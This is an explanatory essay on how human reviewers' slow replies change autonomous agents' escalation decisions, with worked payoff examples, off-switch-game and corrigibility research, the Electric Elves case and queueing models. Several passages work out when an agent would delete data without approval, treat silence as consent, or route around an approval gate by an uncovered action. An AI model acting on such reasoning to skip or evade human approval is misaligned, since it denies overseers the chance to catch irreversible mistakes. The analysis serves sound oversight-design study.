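# How slow human responses to escalation change what autonomous agents do

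## Escalation, approval and the delay before a person answers

An AI agent is a system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, such as running code, searching files, sending messages or changing records, with little or no human direction between steps. When a step is risky or unclear, the agent can hand the decision to a person, which engineers call escalation. The person may answer in seconds, in hours or never.

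Suppose a company runs an agent overnight to tidy a database. At 2 a.m. the agent finds a table that, as far as it can tell, nothing uses any more, and it plans to delete the table next. Deletion would save some storage, but if the agent is wrong, a quarterly report will break and the data may be gone for good. The company's software has an approval gate, which holds each deletion until someone permits it. Only one engineer can give that permission, and she is asleep. She is the reviewer, the person who answers escalations. In many set-ups the reviewer is also the agent's user.

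*A2H* (Liang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a proposed protocol for messages from agents to people, gives deleting a database as one of its two examples of an irreversible action that needs permission. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has a more general rule. The agent should escalate if p < τ, if the action is irreversible, or if its cost exceeds B, where p is the estimated chance of success, τ is a confidence threshold and B is the amount the agent may spend on its own. The rule doesn't account for how long the answer will take, so a deletion triggers escalation at 2 a.m. just as it does at 2 p.m., when the engineer is at her desk.

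Approval gates are common in commercial products. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists systems that have one, including the coding tools Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, Devin, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI.

### Questions, approval requests and handovers

An agent asks a question when it lacks information, such as whether the finance team still uses a table. It requests approval when it has chosen its next step but lacks permission to take it. It hands the job over to a person when it cannot continue, perhaps because its database login has expired or the same command has failed many times.

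Real systems draw these lines in slightly different places. *SemaClaw* (2026), which describes a framework for personal agents, separates approval requests from questions. For an approval request, the software pauses just before the tool runs, and the user can approve, deny or modify the call. For a question, the user's reply goes back to the agent as if a tool had produced it. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) uses a single checkpoint for all of these, where execution pauses for "human permission, clarification, or other input". In the protocol of Liang and colleagues, the closest thing to a handover is a trigger that fires when the agent enters a loop or uses up its allowed reasoning steps.

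An agent's options during a slow response depend on whether it has asked a question, requested approval or handed over the task. If it has asked a question, it can often guess, or look for the answer elsewhere, for instance in the logs of who last read the table. If it needs approval, it cannot get that by searching, so it can proceed without a response only by getting around the approval gate. After a handover, the agent has nothing left to proceed with, and the wait is lost time.

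### The four parts of response delay

Response delay is the time from the agent's request to the moment it can act on the answer. It is the sum of four parts:

- noticing, which lasts until the reviewer sees that there is a request;
- queueing, while she deals with other requests or other work first;
- deciding, in which she reads the request, checks what she needs to check and answers;
- resumption, in which the agent receives the answer, recovers its place in the task and acts.

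In the database example, noticing the alert takes up most of the night. A louder alert on the engineer's phone would shorten that part of the delay but not the other three, and it might make deciding worse if she answers half awake.

An agent can also wait indefinitely for a reply. It can't tell a slow reviewer from one who never got the message. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that needed a file location from a colleague, Alex Turner. The agent addressed its message to Alex but sent it to somebody else. For the remaining 81 turns of the 22-minute run, it reported that it was still waiting for a reply.

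When people take longer to notice an escalation, they also seem to find it harder to decide what to do. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched twelve people use Magentic-UI, an interface for web-browsing agents that requires approval before irreversible actions and lets the user take over the browser. Eight of the twelve wanted to leave the agent running, do something else and come back to review. Several then found the record of its work too wordy to follow when they returned, and one said it was hard to go back after missing the point where something happened. These were one-hour laboratory sessions with employees of a single technology firm, so they show that the difficulty exists but don't measure how it grows with the length of an absence.

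Resuming after a long wait is sometimes difficult. A language model carries nothing over between calls except the text that the surrounding software feeds it, so the agent normally has to reread its whole history. Hunt, Nguyen and Gill (2026), in *The Agent Board*, propose that the agent write a short note to itself before it stops and resume from that. In their simulated trial, the note could replace the history only when it listed the facts that the agent turned out to need. Circumstances can also change during the wait. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a gate that saves the exact call, including its parameters, and runs it once the approval comes. This guarantees that the engineer gets the deletion she approved, but the table may no longer be unused in the morning, so a careful agent would check again.

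Few evaluations measure the parts of this delay separately. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) comes fairly close. For agents that hand control to a person, it lists time to acknowledgment and time to competent control as separate measurements. It also lists the agent's actions during the delay, which are easy to overlook.

### Blocking and non-blocking requests

Whether an agent does anything while it waits for an answer depends on the request. A blocking request stops the agent until the answer arrives, while a non-blocking request puts one action on hold and lets the agent do other work. If an agent asks at 2 a.m. to delete a table as part of a cleanup, a blocking request stops the cleanup, while a non-blocking one lets the agent leave the table in place and move on to the old log files. Once every remaining step depends on the table being deleted, even a non-blocking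 request stops the agent.

Designers disagree about whether an agent should stop all work while it waits for approval of a risky action. Liang and colleagues prescribe what they call a hard block for permission requests, which pauses the agent at once, and a softer block for questions, which pauses only the current thread of work. The gate in *Agent-First Tool API* instead suspends only the risky call and gives the agent a reference number and an estimated wait. The agent can then take up other tasks, tell the user about the pending request or plan an alternative. The paper's stated reason is that a single high-risk operation should not freeze a whole session. The argument for the hard block is presumably that an agent that keeps working may build later steps on the assumption that the request will be approved.

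Keeping an agent waiting for a reply is often expensive, but it doesn't have to be. According to Hunt and his co-authors, ordinary agent software calls the model repeatedly to check for an answer, holds a connection open, or gives up. Under their alternative, the agent posts its request to a shared board and ends its turn, and nothing runs until a reply restarts it. In simulation, the cost of waiting this way stayed flat however long the wait, while the cost of naive repeated checking grew about 165-fold. They also report that a plain program that watched for the reply without using a model was cheaper still. The computing bill for a night's wait can therefore be close to nothing. The lost time is harder for the company to eliminate, because a blocked agent can't turn to another task, as a person would, unless the software gives it one.

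Four of the five agent programs covered by the approval-request tests in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) wait for an answer without any time limit.

### How long agents run, and how often they ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives the most detailed public figures on how long agents run. It covers Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and measures turns, which begin when the agent starts work and end when it finishes, asks something or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in the autumn of 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat as the number of users doubled. The data end in early 2026, and current models can work alone for longer. Luo and Leon-Garcia cite one Codex run of 25 hours and Claude Code projects that lasted several days.

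A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), counted actions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A typical session had about four turns. Each user instruction led to around ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred.

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of practitioners behind 86 deployed systems, in fields from banking to healthcare. Of the 60 who answered the relevant question, 68% said that their agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% said fewer than five. Anthropic's figure of ten is an average of what happened, while the survey's is mostly a limit that teams set because they did not trust the agent to go further. The survey ran from July to October 2025, and some of those limits have probably changed since.

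On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks, and more often than users interrupted it. New users interrupted it in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. If clarification requests were also measured per turn, Claude Code asked for clarification in more than about 5% of turns on the most complex tasks.

In 35% of cases Claude stopped to offer a choice between approaches, in 21% to gather diagnostic information or test results, in 13% to clarify a vague request and in 12% to get missing credentials or access. Only 11% of stops were for approval or confirmation before an action. Claude itself classified the reasons, using a sample of 500,000 turns. These stops are separate from the approval prompts issued by the surrounding software, which Claude Code requires by default for each action. Anthropic estimated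 that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public interface were irreversible. The deletion at 2 a.m. is therefore unusual, and most of what reviewers see is much less consequential.

The number of agents per person varies enormously. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, measured how many Codex agents each user had working at the same moment, at that user's peak during one week in June 2026:

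| Users | Never more than one agent at a time |
|---|---|
| Individual accounts | 63.9% |
| Organisations outside OpenAI | 67.4% |
| OpenAI staff | 10.7% |

At OpenAI, 28.6% of users had five or more agents running at once. The median employee's agents worked for 2.5 hours on the day measured, while those of the heaviest 1% of users worked for about 71 hours a day in total, across many parallel agents. OpenAI makes Codex and doesn't limit how much its staff use it, so these figures are better evidence of where heavy use leads than of use at a typical company. Most people outside OpenAI review requests from only one agent, and the delay is mostly the time they take to notice a request. When someone runs five agents, the time requests spend waiting behind one another also starts to matter.

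All these figures describe working time. Johnston and colleagues removed every gap of more than 30 minutes from their run times because such gaps often meant that the agent was waiting for its user. This suited their purpose, but it excluded the long delays that matter here. Liang and colleagues put human response times at "minutes to hours" without measuring them. The survey offers some indirect evidence of how much delay people can tolerate. Of its respondents, 66% could accept waiting minutes or longer for the agent's own response, and only five of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed needed answers in real time. Many deployments could presumably tolerate a reviewer who takes a few minutes, but the same can't be assumed for one who takes all night.

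### What a long wait could change

Suppose the engineer never answers before morning. The agent could start deleting tables without asking. It could ask less often, either by counting more tables as clearly unused or by leaving every doubtful one alone. It could also ask earlier, giving the engineer a list of candidate tables before she goes home, which is probably the best outcome. The engineer, facing a page of requests each morning, could approve them hastily. Or the company could get tired of the arrangement and remove the approval requirement.

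Each of these is plausible, but some have little other support. On removal of the approval gate, for example, *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* says that harmless approval requests push people towards a more permissive setting, but labels this a belief based on a single observation. Anthropic's data show that users switch to full automatic approval more often as they gain experience. Either growing trust or impatience could explain this, and the study did not measure how long users kept agents waiting.

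## When waiting for an answer is worth its cost

The argument that slow answers make agents ask less often needs three premises:

1. When the agent decides whether to ask, it takes account of the waiting cost, which is what the user loses while a decision is pending, such as idle time or a missed deadline.
2. A longer response delay raises the waiting cost.
3. The agent controls whether it asks.

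If all three are true, a long enough delay makes the loss from waiting greater than the expected gain from having a person decide. The agent then does better to act alone or drop the step.

An agent that follows a fixed rule, such as the one in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, ignores the downsides of waiting. An agent that weighs them must also estimate how long the answer will take. Without a clock or a record of earlier replies, it has nothing to base the estimate on, so the true delay can't affect its first request. Experiments are needed to find out whether current language models take the downsides of asking into account.

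A longer delay doesn't always do more harm, either. If the request is non-blocking and the agent has other work, a table it is unsure about can stay in the database until morning and take up only a little storage. And once a deadline has passed, another hour without an answer may add nothing to the loss.

An approval gate that holds every deletion removes the agent's choice of whether to ask before deleting. The agent may still choose not to delete, or find an action the gate doesn't cover, such as emptying the table. So the third premise, that the agent has control, is false for the action the gate holds but not for the agent's behaviour as a whole. Questions involve no gate, so the agent usually has full control over them.

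### A worked example: the table at 2 a.m.

Suppose that deleting the table gains 10 if nobody uses it, which has a probability of 0.9, and loses 50 if somebody does. The numbers are invented and the units arbitrary. Deleting without asking is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average, and leaving the table alone is worth 0. A perfect reviewer would approve every safe deletion and block every harmful one, raising the average to 0.9 × 10 = 9. Asking therefore adds 5, all of it from the loss that the reviewer prevents.

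If each hour of waiting loses 1 unit of value and the agent knows when the answer will come, it should wait up to 5 hours. If the engineer reaches her desk at 9 a.m., an agent that asks her at 2 a.m. would have to wait seven hours. An agent that followed this calculation, with no gate to stop it, would therefore delete the table without her answer. At 5 a.m. it would wait for her, because she would be at her desk in four hours.

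Real reviewers miss some harmful requests. Let q be the catch rate, the share of harmful requests that the reviewer blocks. A fraction 1 − q of the harmful deletions then gets through, so the payoff from asking is 9 − 5(1 − q), or 4 + 5q. The value of asking falls to 5q, and the longest worthwhile wait falls to 5q hours. At q = 0.136, a figure from work on overloaded reviewers, that wait is about 41 minutes. A reviewer who takes three hours to answer is worth consulting only if she catches at least 60% of harmful requests.

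Reviewers also block actions they should approve. If the reviewer wrongly refuses a fraction r of the safe deletions, the value of asking becomes 5q − 9r. With q at 0.136 and r at 0.1, this is slightly negative, and the agent would do better to delete the table without asking, even if she answered instantly.

The result also depends on the agent's estimate of the damage. Suppose it overlooks the quarterly report and counts the loss as 5 instead of 50. It then estimates that deleting without asking is worth 8.5 and that asking adds only 0.5, so it will wait no more than 30 minutes when a wait of five hours would be justified. This is probably the most worrying feature of the example, because an agent is likely to underestimate a loss in the cases where the reviewer has information it lacks.

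### A deadline instead of an hourly cost

Now suppose that waiting has no downside until 6 a.m., four hours after the request, when the cleanup has to end. The reviewer is perfect again, but nobody knows when she will answer. Assume that her response times follow an exponential distribution, so she is as likely to answer in the next minute after three hours of silence as she was at the start. If her mean response time is m hours, the chance that she answers before the deadline is 1 − e^(−4/m), which is 86% for a mean of 2 hours and 39% for a mean of 8.

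The agent can delete the table at once, ask and drop the task if no answer comes, or ask and delete the table at the deadline if no answer comes. Their expected payoffs are:

| | Mean response 2 hours | Mean response 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Delete at once | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Ask, drop the task on silence | 7.8 | 3.5 |
| Ask, delete on silence | 8.3 | 6.0 |

If the agent drops a task when it gets no answer, asking is worthwhile only when the mean response time is below about 6.8 hours. With slower responses, the agent loses more by abandoning safe deletions than it gains from having harmful ones blocked. The argument from delay holds in this case, since the same agent, using the same table, asks a quick reviewer but bypasses a slow one.

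Asking and then deleting at the deadline is never worse on average than deleting at once, because this version has no penalty for asking. But this policy treats silence as consent. With a mean response time of 8 hours, the agent would delete the table 61% of the time without anyone having looked at the request. It would destroy a table in use about 6% of the time, compared with 10% if it deleted at once and never if it dropped the task when no one answered.

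The higher average for deleting on silence also depends on the agent's confidence that the table is unused. With a gain of 10 and a loss of 50, deleting without an answer beats dropping the task only if that probability exceeds 83%. An agent that counted the loss as 5 would set the threshold at 33%, and would delete tables that were probably in use when nobody answered. A company may reasonably want to set the timeout default (what the software does when time runs out) itself rather than leave it to the agent's estimate.

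### How sure an agent must be to act alone

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate*, derive a general threshold for escalation. In their model, an agent predicts which of two options a person would choose and is right with probability p. If the agent escalates, the person incurs a labour cost c₁ for the time and effort of deciding. If it acts and is wrong, the person incurs a larger error cost c₂. Acting correctly incurs no cost.

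Acting therefore has an expected cost of (1 − p)c₂, and escalating costs c₁ for certain. The agent should escalate when

c₁ < (1 − p)c₂.

Dividing by c₂ and rearranging gives

p < 1 − c₁/c₂.

If a mistake is four times as bad as an escalation, the agent should escalate whenever it is less than 75% likely to be right. If a mistake is fifty times as bad, the threshold is 98%. The idea predates language models, and *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* credits Chow (1970) with the cost-based model of a classifier that may abstain when it is uncertain.

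The labour cost c₁ contains no term for delay, but it is easy to add one. In the table example the error cost is 50, and if the reviewer's own time is free, the cost of escalating is just the number of hours t that the agent waits. The threshold is then 1 − t/50:

| Known wait | Escalate if the chance of being right is below |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 98% |
| 5 hours | 90% |
| 8 hours | 84% |

At five hours the threshold equals the agent's 90% confidence, so five hours was the longest wait worth accepting. The gain of 10 doesn't affect the threshold because a perfect reviewer approves the safe deletions, so the agent gets that gain whether or not it asks.

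DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju define the correct answer as whatever the person prefers, so their reviewer can't be wrong. If a reviewer catches only a fraction q of errors, escalation prevents only that fraction of the expected loss, and the threshold becomes 1 − t/(50q). For a one-hour wait at q = 0.136, the threshold falls from 98% to about 85%.

The threshold also assumes that the agent knows p. Their second theorem shows that when the agent's estimate is off by a constant amount, the expected loss rises with the size of the error in either direction. With a three-hour wait for the engineer, the threshold is 94%. An agent whose true chance of being right is 90% should ask, and would get 9 − 3 = 6. If it estimates its chance at 95%, it deletes the table and gets 4. The models that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested differed widely in the thresholds they seemed to apply, and most overestimated their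 own accuracy.

### The off-switch game with a waiting cost

According to a well-known argument, a suitably designed agent would always choose to ask. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that aims to do what is best for a human but is unsure how much she would value a particular action. The robot can act without consulting her, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off. Acting has an unknown value U to the human, and switching off has a value of 0.

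If she is rational, she permits the action exactly when U is at least 0. The robot's gain from waiting, compared with the better of its other two options, is then the smaller of two quantities:

- the average benefit it would forgo by switching itself off, E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0);
- the average harm it would cause by acting directly, E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0).

For the database table these are 9 and 5, so the gain is 5, the same as the value of asking. Neither quantity can be negative, and both are positive whenever the action could be either good or bad. So the robot never loses by waiting, and it gains if it has any real doubt. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this holds even when the robot is highly confident that the action is good.

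The guarantee holds only if waiting for the human's answer doesn't reduce the value of the action. In the game, an action has the same value whether the robot takes it immediately or waits for her approval. If waiting reduces that value by c, the robot should defer only when it gains more than c from her answer, and that gain may be very small for a confident robot.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) uses an example from Stuart Russell, one of the inventors of the off-switch game, to show how small the gain from asking can be. A personal assistant is considering booking an expensive hotel for its user, Alice. In one version, it treats every value to her from −40 to 60 as equally likely. Booking at once is worth 10 on average and asking first is worth 18, a gain of 8. In the other version, the range is −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40 and asking first is worth 40.5, a gain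 of only 0.5. If each hour of waiting reduces the value by 1, the doubtful assistant would wait up to eight hours for Alice and the confident one up to half an hour.

Neth links the result to a theorem by the statistician I. J. Good, who proved that an ideal decision maker never expects to lose by learning more before choosing. The theorem also assumes that learning is free. Neth's main objections apply even when waiting is free. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes can sometimes be right to refuse free information, because the information might mislead it. The assistant might also mishear Alice. In the confident version of the hotel example, a chance of just over 1.2% that it mistakes a yes for a no, or the reverse, cancels the gain of 0.5.

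Freedman and Gleave made the objection about cost directly in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (2022). In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, an agent tries to satisfy human preferences that it has to learn. A corrigible agent is willing to let people correct it or switch it off. The paper shows that small changes to any of three assumptions can make the agent stop deferring: that the game is played once, that the human is rational and that her feedback is free. It also suggests that the remaining corrigibility may still protect against the most catastrophic outcomes. The example fits this. If the possible loss were 5,000 instead of 50, deleting without asking would be worth −491 on average, so an agent that found the wait too long would leave the table alone, which is worth 0. But the agent has to recognise the size of the loss, which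 the agent that overlooked the quarterly report failed to do.

The case for waiting is also weaker when the human makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a human who occasionally makes the wrong choice, mostly when little is at stake. The robot then gains more from waiting when it is more uncertain, and less when the human is more likely to overrule it for no good reason. They give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot more uncertain than its evidence warrants, because that makes it less useful.

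In some cases asking is a mistake even when the answer is free and the person is perfectly rational. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give an example that also involves deletion. A user wants an assistant to remove some files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the deletion code is written for the old version or the new one. Neither can see what the other knows, and all four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs:

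| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user does best by saying yes on version 2.0 and no on version 1.0, for an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant asks only about new code, which might crash the computer, and runs old code without asking, since old code can at worst fail harmlessly. This advantage disappears if the assistant can tell the user everything it has seen, because she can then make the whole decision herself. The value of asking therefore depends partly on how much information the request gives the reviewer, and both short prompts and careless reviewers reduce it.

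An agent can lose more by waiting when other agents are present. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, examine whether agents still have an incentive to defer when several of them interact. An agent that expects a rival to act first has a reason not to wait that doesn't exist in the game with one robot and one human.

### Electric Elves and the five-minute time limit

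These models are simpler than a working office. A research group at the University of Southern California met the problem in practice in 2000. It had built a system called Electric Elves, which gave each person a software agent, named Friday, to reschedule meetings, order lunch and find speakers. About ten people used it from June to December. According to a later account, *Electric Elves* (2008), the project set out to study how agents coordinate, and nobody had anticipated several of the questions it raised, including how much an agent should decide alone.

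Friday's most frequent and most difficult decision was whether its user would reach a meeting on time. The user usually knew best but was often away from the screen. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) report in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* that the first version of Friday learned from its user's past choices when to decide alone and when to ask. Once it had asked, it waited indefinitely, while the other people sat in the meeting room not knowing whether to start.

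The researchers then gave users five minutes to reply, after which Friday decided for itself. This helped at first, but one Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time ran out, and another volunteered Tambe for a presentation he didn't want to give. Some failures had other causes. Tambe's Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had overgeneralised from its training examples, and another Friday postponed a single meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.

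The group solved this by having the agent plan a sequence of moves in advance, which they called a transfer-of-control strategy. In their notation, H means the agent gives the decision to the human, A means the agent decides, and D means the agent changes the arrangements to give the user more time to answer, such as by moving the meeting back 15 minutes. The five-minute rule is written H(5)A. Under HDHA, a strategy that waits longer, the agent asks the user, postpones the meeting if there is no reply, gives the user more time, and only then decides.

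They score each strategy by the quality of the eventual decision minus the waiting cost, averaged over the times at which the person might reply. For a strategy that asks and takes the decision back at time T, this is

∫₀ᵀ P(t)[Q_H − W(t)] dt + P(no reply by T) × [Q_A − W(T)],

where P(t) is the probability density of a reply at time t, W(t) is the waiting cost up to then, and Q_H and Q_A are the quality of the human's and the agent's decisions. With Q_H = 9, Q_A = 4, no waiting cost and T = 4 hours, the formula gives the 6.0 for asking an eight-hour reviewer and deleting on silence.

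Users replied in about five minutes on average when Friday reached them at their workstations, and in about an hour through a handheld computer. Scerri and colleagues calculated the expected value of several strategies, including these two cases:

| | Small meeting, user in the office | Large meeting, user away from the department |
|---|---|---|
| Decide at once (A) | 14.8 | 14.6 |
| Ask and wait indefinitely (H) | −277 | about −2 × 10¹⁷ |
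| Ask, then decide (HA) | 41.9 | 14.6 |
| Ask, postpone, then decide (HDA) | 42.05 | 7.7 |

The enormous negative figure comes from assuming that the penalty for waiting grows exponentially, so it shouldn't be read literally. It is more useful to compare deciding at once with asking first. Asking first almost triples the expected value for the small meeting with the user nearby, but adds nothing for the large meeting with the user away.

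In the analysis, an agent should stop waiting and make the decision itself once the expected cost of further waiting exceeds the advantage of the human's decision over its own. If the waiting cost doesn't accelerate and the chance of a reply stays constant, an agent that was right to ask should wait indefinitely.

The five-hour limit in the database example therefore applies to the wait still ahead, however long the agent has already waited. Suppose each hour of waiting carries a penalty of 1 and the engineer's response times are exponential with a mean of four hours. The agent should ask her, and if she hasn't replied after six hours, it should keep waiting, because the expected remaining wait is still four hours.

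In practice, an agent can usually infer something from silence. Suppose the engineer is equally likely to be at her desk, where she takes ten minutes on average to reply, or asleep, where she takes eight hours. If an answer improves the outcome by 5 points over acting alone and each hour of delay subtracts 1, waiting is worthwhile while the expected reply rate is at least one every five hours. After about 44 minutes without a reply, she is almost certainly asleep, and the expected rate falls below that threshold. A time limit is the right policy here, but only if the agent's own decision is good enough to fall back on. According to Scerri and colleagues, the five-minute rule did well when Friday's judgement was about as good as the user's and badly when the user's was ten times better.

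Postponing the meeting is useful when the user might not reply in time but might if given longer. It has little value when she is very likely to reply anyway, or unlikely to reply even with extra time. An agent tidying a database might do the equivalent by archiving a table and leaving the deletion for the morning, which would turn an urgent decision into one that can wait.

The group chose among strategies using a Markov decision process, a standard method for computing the best action in every situation when outcomes are uncertain. It covered 2,800 situations for each meeting, and the researchers varied the inputs to see how many of those situations would lead Friday to ask. Friday asked in fewer situations as the mean response time rose, and beyond some point it stopped asking. The drop was fairly sudden because the gap between Friday's judgement and the user's often fell in a narrow range.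 When asking took little enough effort, Friday still asked in some situations despite a long expected wait.

This directly supports the claim that delay reduces asking, but only for an agent built to make this calculation. It doesn't show that a language model would behave the same way. When the researchers raised the penalty for keeping colleagues waiting, Friday at first asked more often and only later less. It had little reason to ask while the penalty was low, because its own mistakes did little harm, and a slow reply became too risky once the penalty was high. Raising the penalty for waiting can therefore increase asking if it also raises the penalty for mistakes.

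Users could also overrule the calculation. Some forbade Friday to act alone in certain situations, such as when they were in their offices at meeting time and knew they would always answer. Others forbade it to move meetings to lunchtime. For those decisions, Friday could not choose whether to ask, however long the user took to respond.

In daily use, the new version monitored nearly 700 meetings over seven months and never repeated the old version's serious errors. The evidence comes from the researchers' own group, without a controlled comparison, and a wrongly postponed meeting is much easier to repair than a deleted table. People also adapted to the agents, and some began arriving a minute or two early in case Friday decided they were late and postponed the meeting.

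The model covers one decision at a time and takes the person's response time as given. Scerri and colleagues recognised this as a limitation, because an agent that hands many decisions to the same user makes a prompt reply to any of them less likely.

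## Why delay grows faster than the number of agents

The engineer in the database example had one agent and one request. Suppose the company now runs several agents during the day, and all of them send their requests to her. She takes an average of two minutes per request, so she can handle 30 an hour, and each agent sends 2 an hour at unpredictable times. Ten agents keep her busy two-thirds of the time, but the average request takes six minutes to get an answer because others are often ahead of it.

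The simplest model of this is the single-server queue. One reviewer takes requests in order of arrival, and both the gaps between requests and the time each one needs follow exponential distributions. If requests arrive at rate λ and she can answer them at rate μ, the average delay is

W = 1/(μ − λ).

To see why, let L be the average number of requests that a new one finds ahead of it, including the one she is working on. Each of these requests, like the new one, takes her 1/μ on average, so W = (L + 1)/μ. By Little's law, the average number of requests in the system equals the arrival rate times the average time each one stays, so L = λW. Substituting this and solving for W gives the formula.

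With ten agents, W is 1/(30 − 20) of an hour, or 6 minutes. With fourteen, it is 1/(30 − 28) of an hour, or 30 minutes, so 40% more agents means five times the delay. At fifteen, requests arrive as fast as she can answer them, and the queue has no stable length, because a burst of requests leaves a backlog she has no spare time to clear and she can't work ahead in quiet moments.

The formula covers only queueing and deciding, so it leaves out time when the engineer is away. If she is away for an hour, ten agents leave her 20 requests, which take about two hours to clear because new ones keep coming in. Fourteen agents leave 28, which take about 14 hours to clear because she handles only two more requests an hour than arrive.

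Speeding up the agents has the same effect as adding more of them. If each agent works twice as fast and so sends 4 requests an hour, she reaches her limit at seven or eight agents.

### Blocked agents send no further requests

The formula assumes that requests keep arriving however long the queue gets. That is roughly right for agents that make non-blocking requests and have plenty of other work. But an agent that makes a blocking request stops and sends nothing more until it gets an answer. Queueing theorists call this the machine-repair problem, in which one mechanic looks after several machines and a broken machine can't break down again until she fixes it.

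Suppose each agent works for 30 minutes on average, sends a request and then stops. The standard solution to the machine-repair problem gives these averages:

| Agents | Delay if agents keep sending | Delay if agents stop and wait | Agents working at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 minutes | 2.6 minutes | 4.6 |
| 10 | 6 minutes | 3.9 minutes | 8.8 |
| 14 | 30 minutes | 5.9 minutes | 11.7 |
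| 15 | no stable value | 6.6 minutes | 12.3 |
| 20 | no stable value | 11.9 minutes | 14.3 |
| 30 | no stable value | 30 minutes | 15.0 |

The queue can no longer grow without limit, because it can't hold more requests than there are agents. Delay still grows faster than the number of agents: it triples when the number of agents doubles from ten to twenty. Much of the loss now comes from agents sitting idle. With thirty agents, half are waiting at any moment, so the company gets the work of fifteen. The last ten add less than one agent's worth of work. A manager who looked only at the delay might not notice the loss, because a 12-minute wait with twenty agents sounds tolerable.

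### Uneven reviews and skipped checks

Delay also depends on how much reviews vary in length. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a more general formula for the average wait before the reviewer starts on a task:

wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × average review time.

ρ is the share of her time she spends on reviews, and c² measures how uneven the review times are (their variance divided by the square of their mean). Exponential review times have a c² of 1, so with fourteen agents the wait is 14 × 1 × 2 = 28 minutes. Adding the two-minute review gives the same 30 minutes as the simpler formula.

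Suppose instead that nine requests in ten take the engineer 30 seconds and the tenth takes 15½ minutes. The average is still two minutes, but c² is now about 5, and with fourteen agents the delay rises to about 87 minutes. Approval requests may well look like this, with many harmless commands and an occasional one that needs investigation.

Bartolucci and Vivo apply the formula to a team that reviews AI drafts, where missed errors come back later as extra work. In their example, a task takes an hour by hand and an average of 0.85 hours with AI, including review and rework. Times vary much more with AI, because most drafts need half an hour and a few need far longer. When fewer than about 0.76 tasks arrive an hour, they wait longer with AI than they would by hand. Above that rate, the manual team is so close to its limit that AI's shorter average time matters more than the added variation.

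In their model, congestion also changes how much a reviewer checks. Every minute she spends on one draft delays everything behind it, so her time becomes dearer as the queue grows. Her best policy is to check a draft only if its chance of containing an error exceeds

θ/(κK),

where θ is the cost of an extra unit of her time, κ is how quickly checking removes risk, and K is the loss from an error that gets through. In one calibration, Bartolucci and Vivo make risky drafts more common. The extra checking lengthens the queue, which raises θ from 0.43 to 1.32, and the threshold goes from about 11% to 33%. By their formula, a draft with a 25% chance of error would get about 26 minutes of checking in the first case and none in the second.

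So a reviewer who skips checks under load may be neither tired nor careless. But this result describes an ideal reviewer, and the paper doesn't observe any real ones. The model also assumes that the team has to repair the errors it misses, which gives the team some reason to keep checking. If somebody else has to restore the deleted table, skipping a check only shortens the engineer's queue.

### How many robots one person can supervise

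Robotics researchers met the same problem long before language models. In 2003, Olsen and Goodrich proposed a measure called fan-out, the number of robots that one person can operate at once. It depends on neglect time, which is how long a robot can usefully be left alone, and on interaction time, which is how long the operator needs to set it going again:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time)/interaction time.

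If each agent works alone for 30 minutes and then needs two minutes of the engineer's time, the fan-out is 16. But she could keep all 16 agents busy only if no two ever needed her at once. If their requests come at random times, an average of about 13 of the 16 are working under the machine-repair model.

Cummings and Mitchell added the missing waits in a 2008 study of operators controlling several simulated drones. A drone may wait while the operator works out what it needs, while she deals with another drone, or because she has lost track and hasn't noticed that it needs attention. Including these waits cut the predicted number of drones per operator by up to 67%, and lost awareness contributed most. Even when the drones were highly automated and the operator stepped in only for exceptions, the prediction fell by 36%. Controlling drones is a different job from reading approval requests,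 so the percentages probably don't carry over. But the finding suggests that queueing may be the smaller part of the problem, and that noticing which agents need attention also gets harder as their number grows.

Researchers later studied which robot the operator should help first. Dahiya and colleagues (2022), for instance, looked for conditions under which she can score each robot's priority separately and help the one with the highest score.

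### Search, ask or work

An agent that needs information rather than permission can shorten the queue by finding the answer itself. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model several agents that share one person. Their running example is a procurement manager whose agents each handle one purchase. Each agent lacks a requirement, such as the longest acceptable delivery time, which might be in the records of earlier orders.

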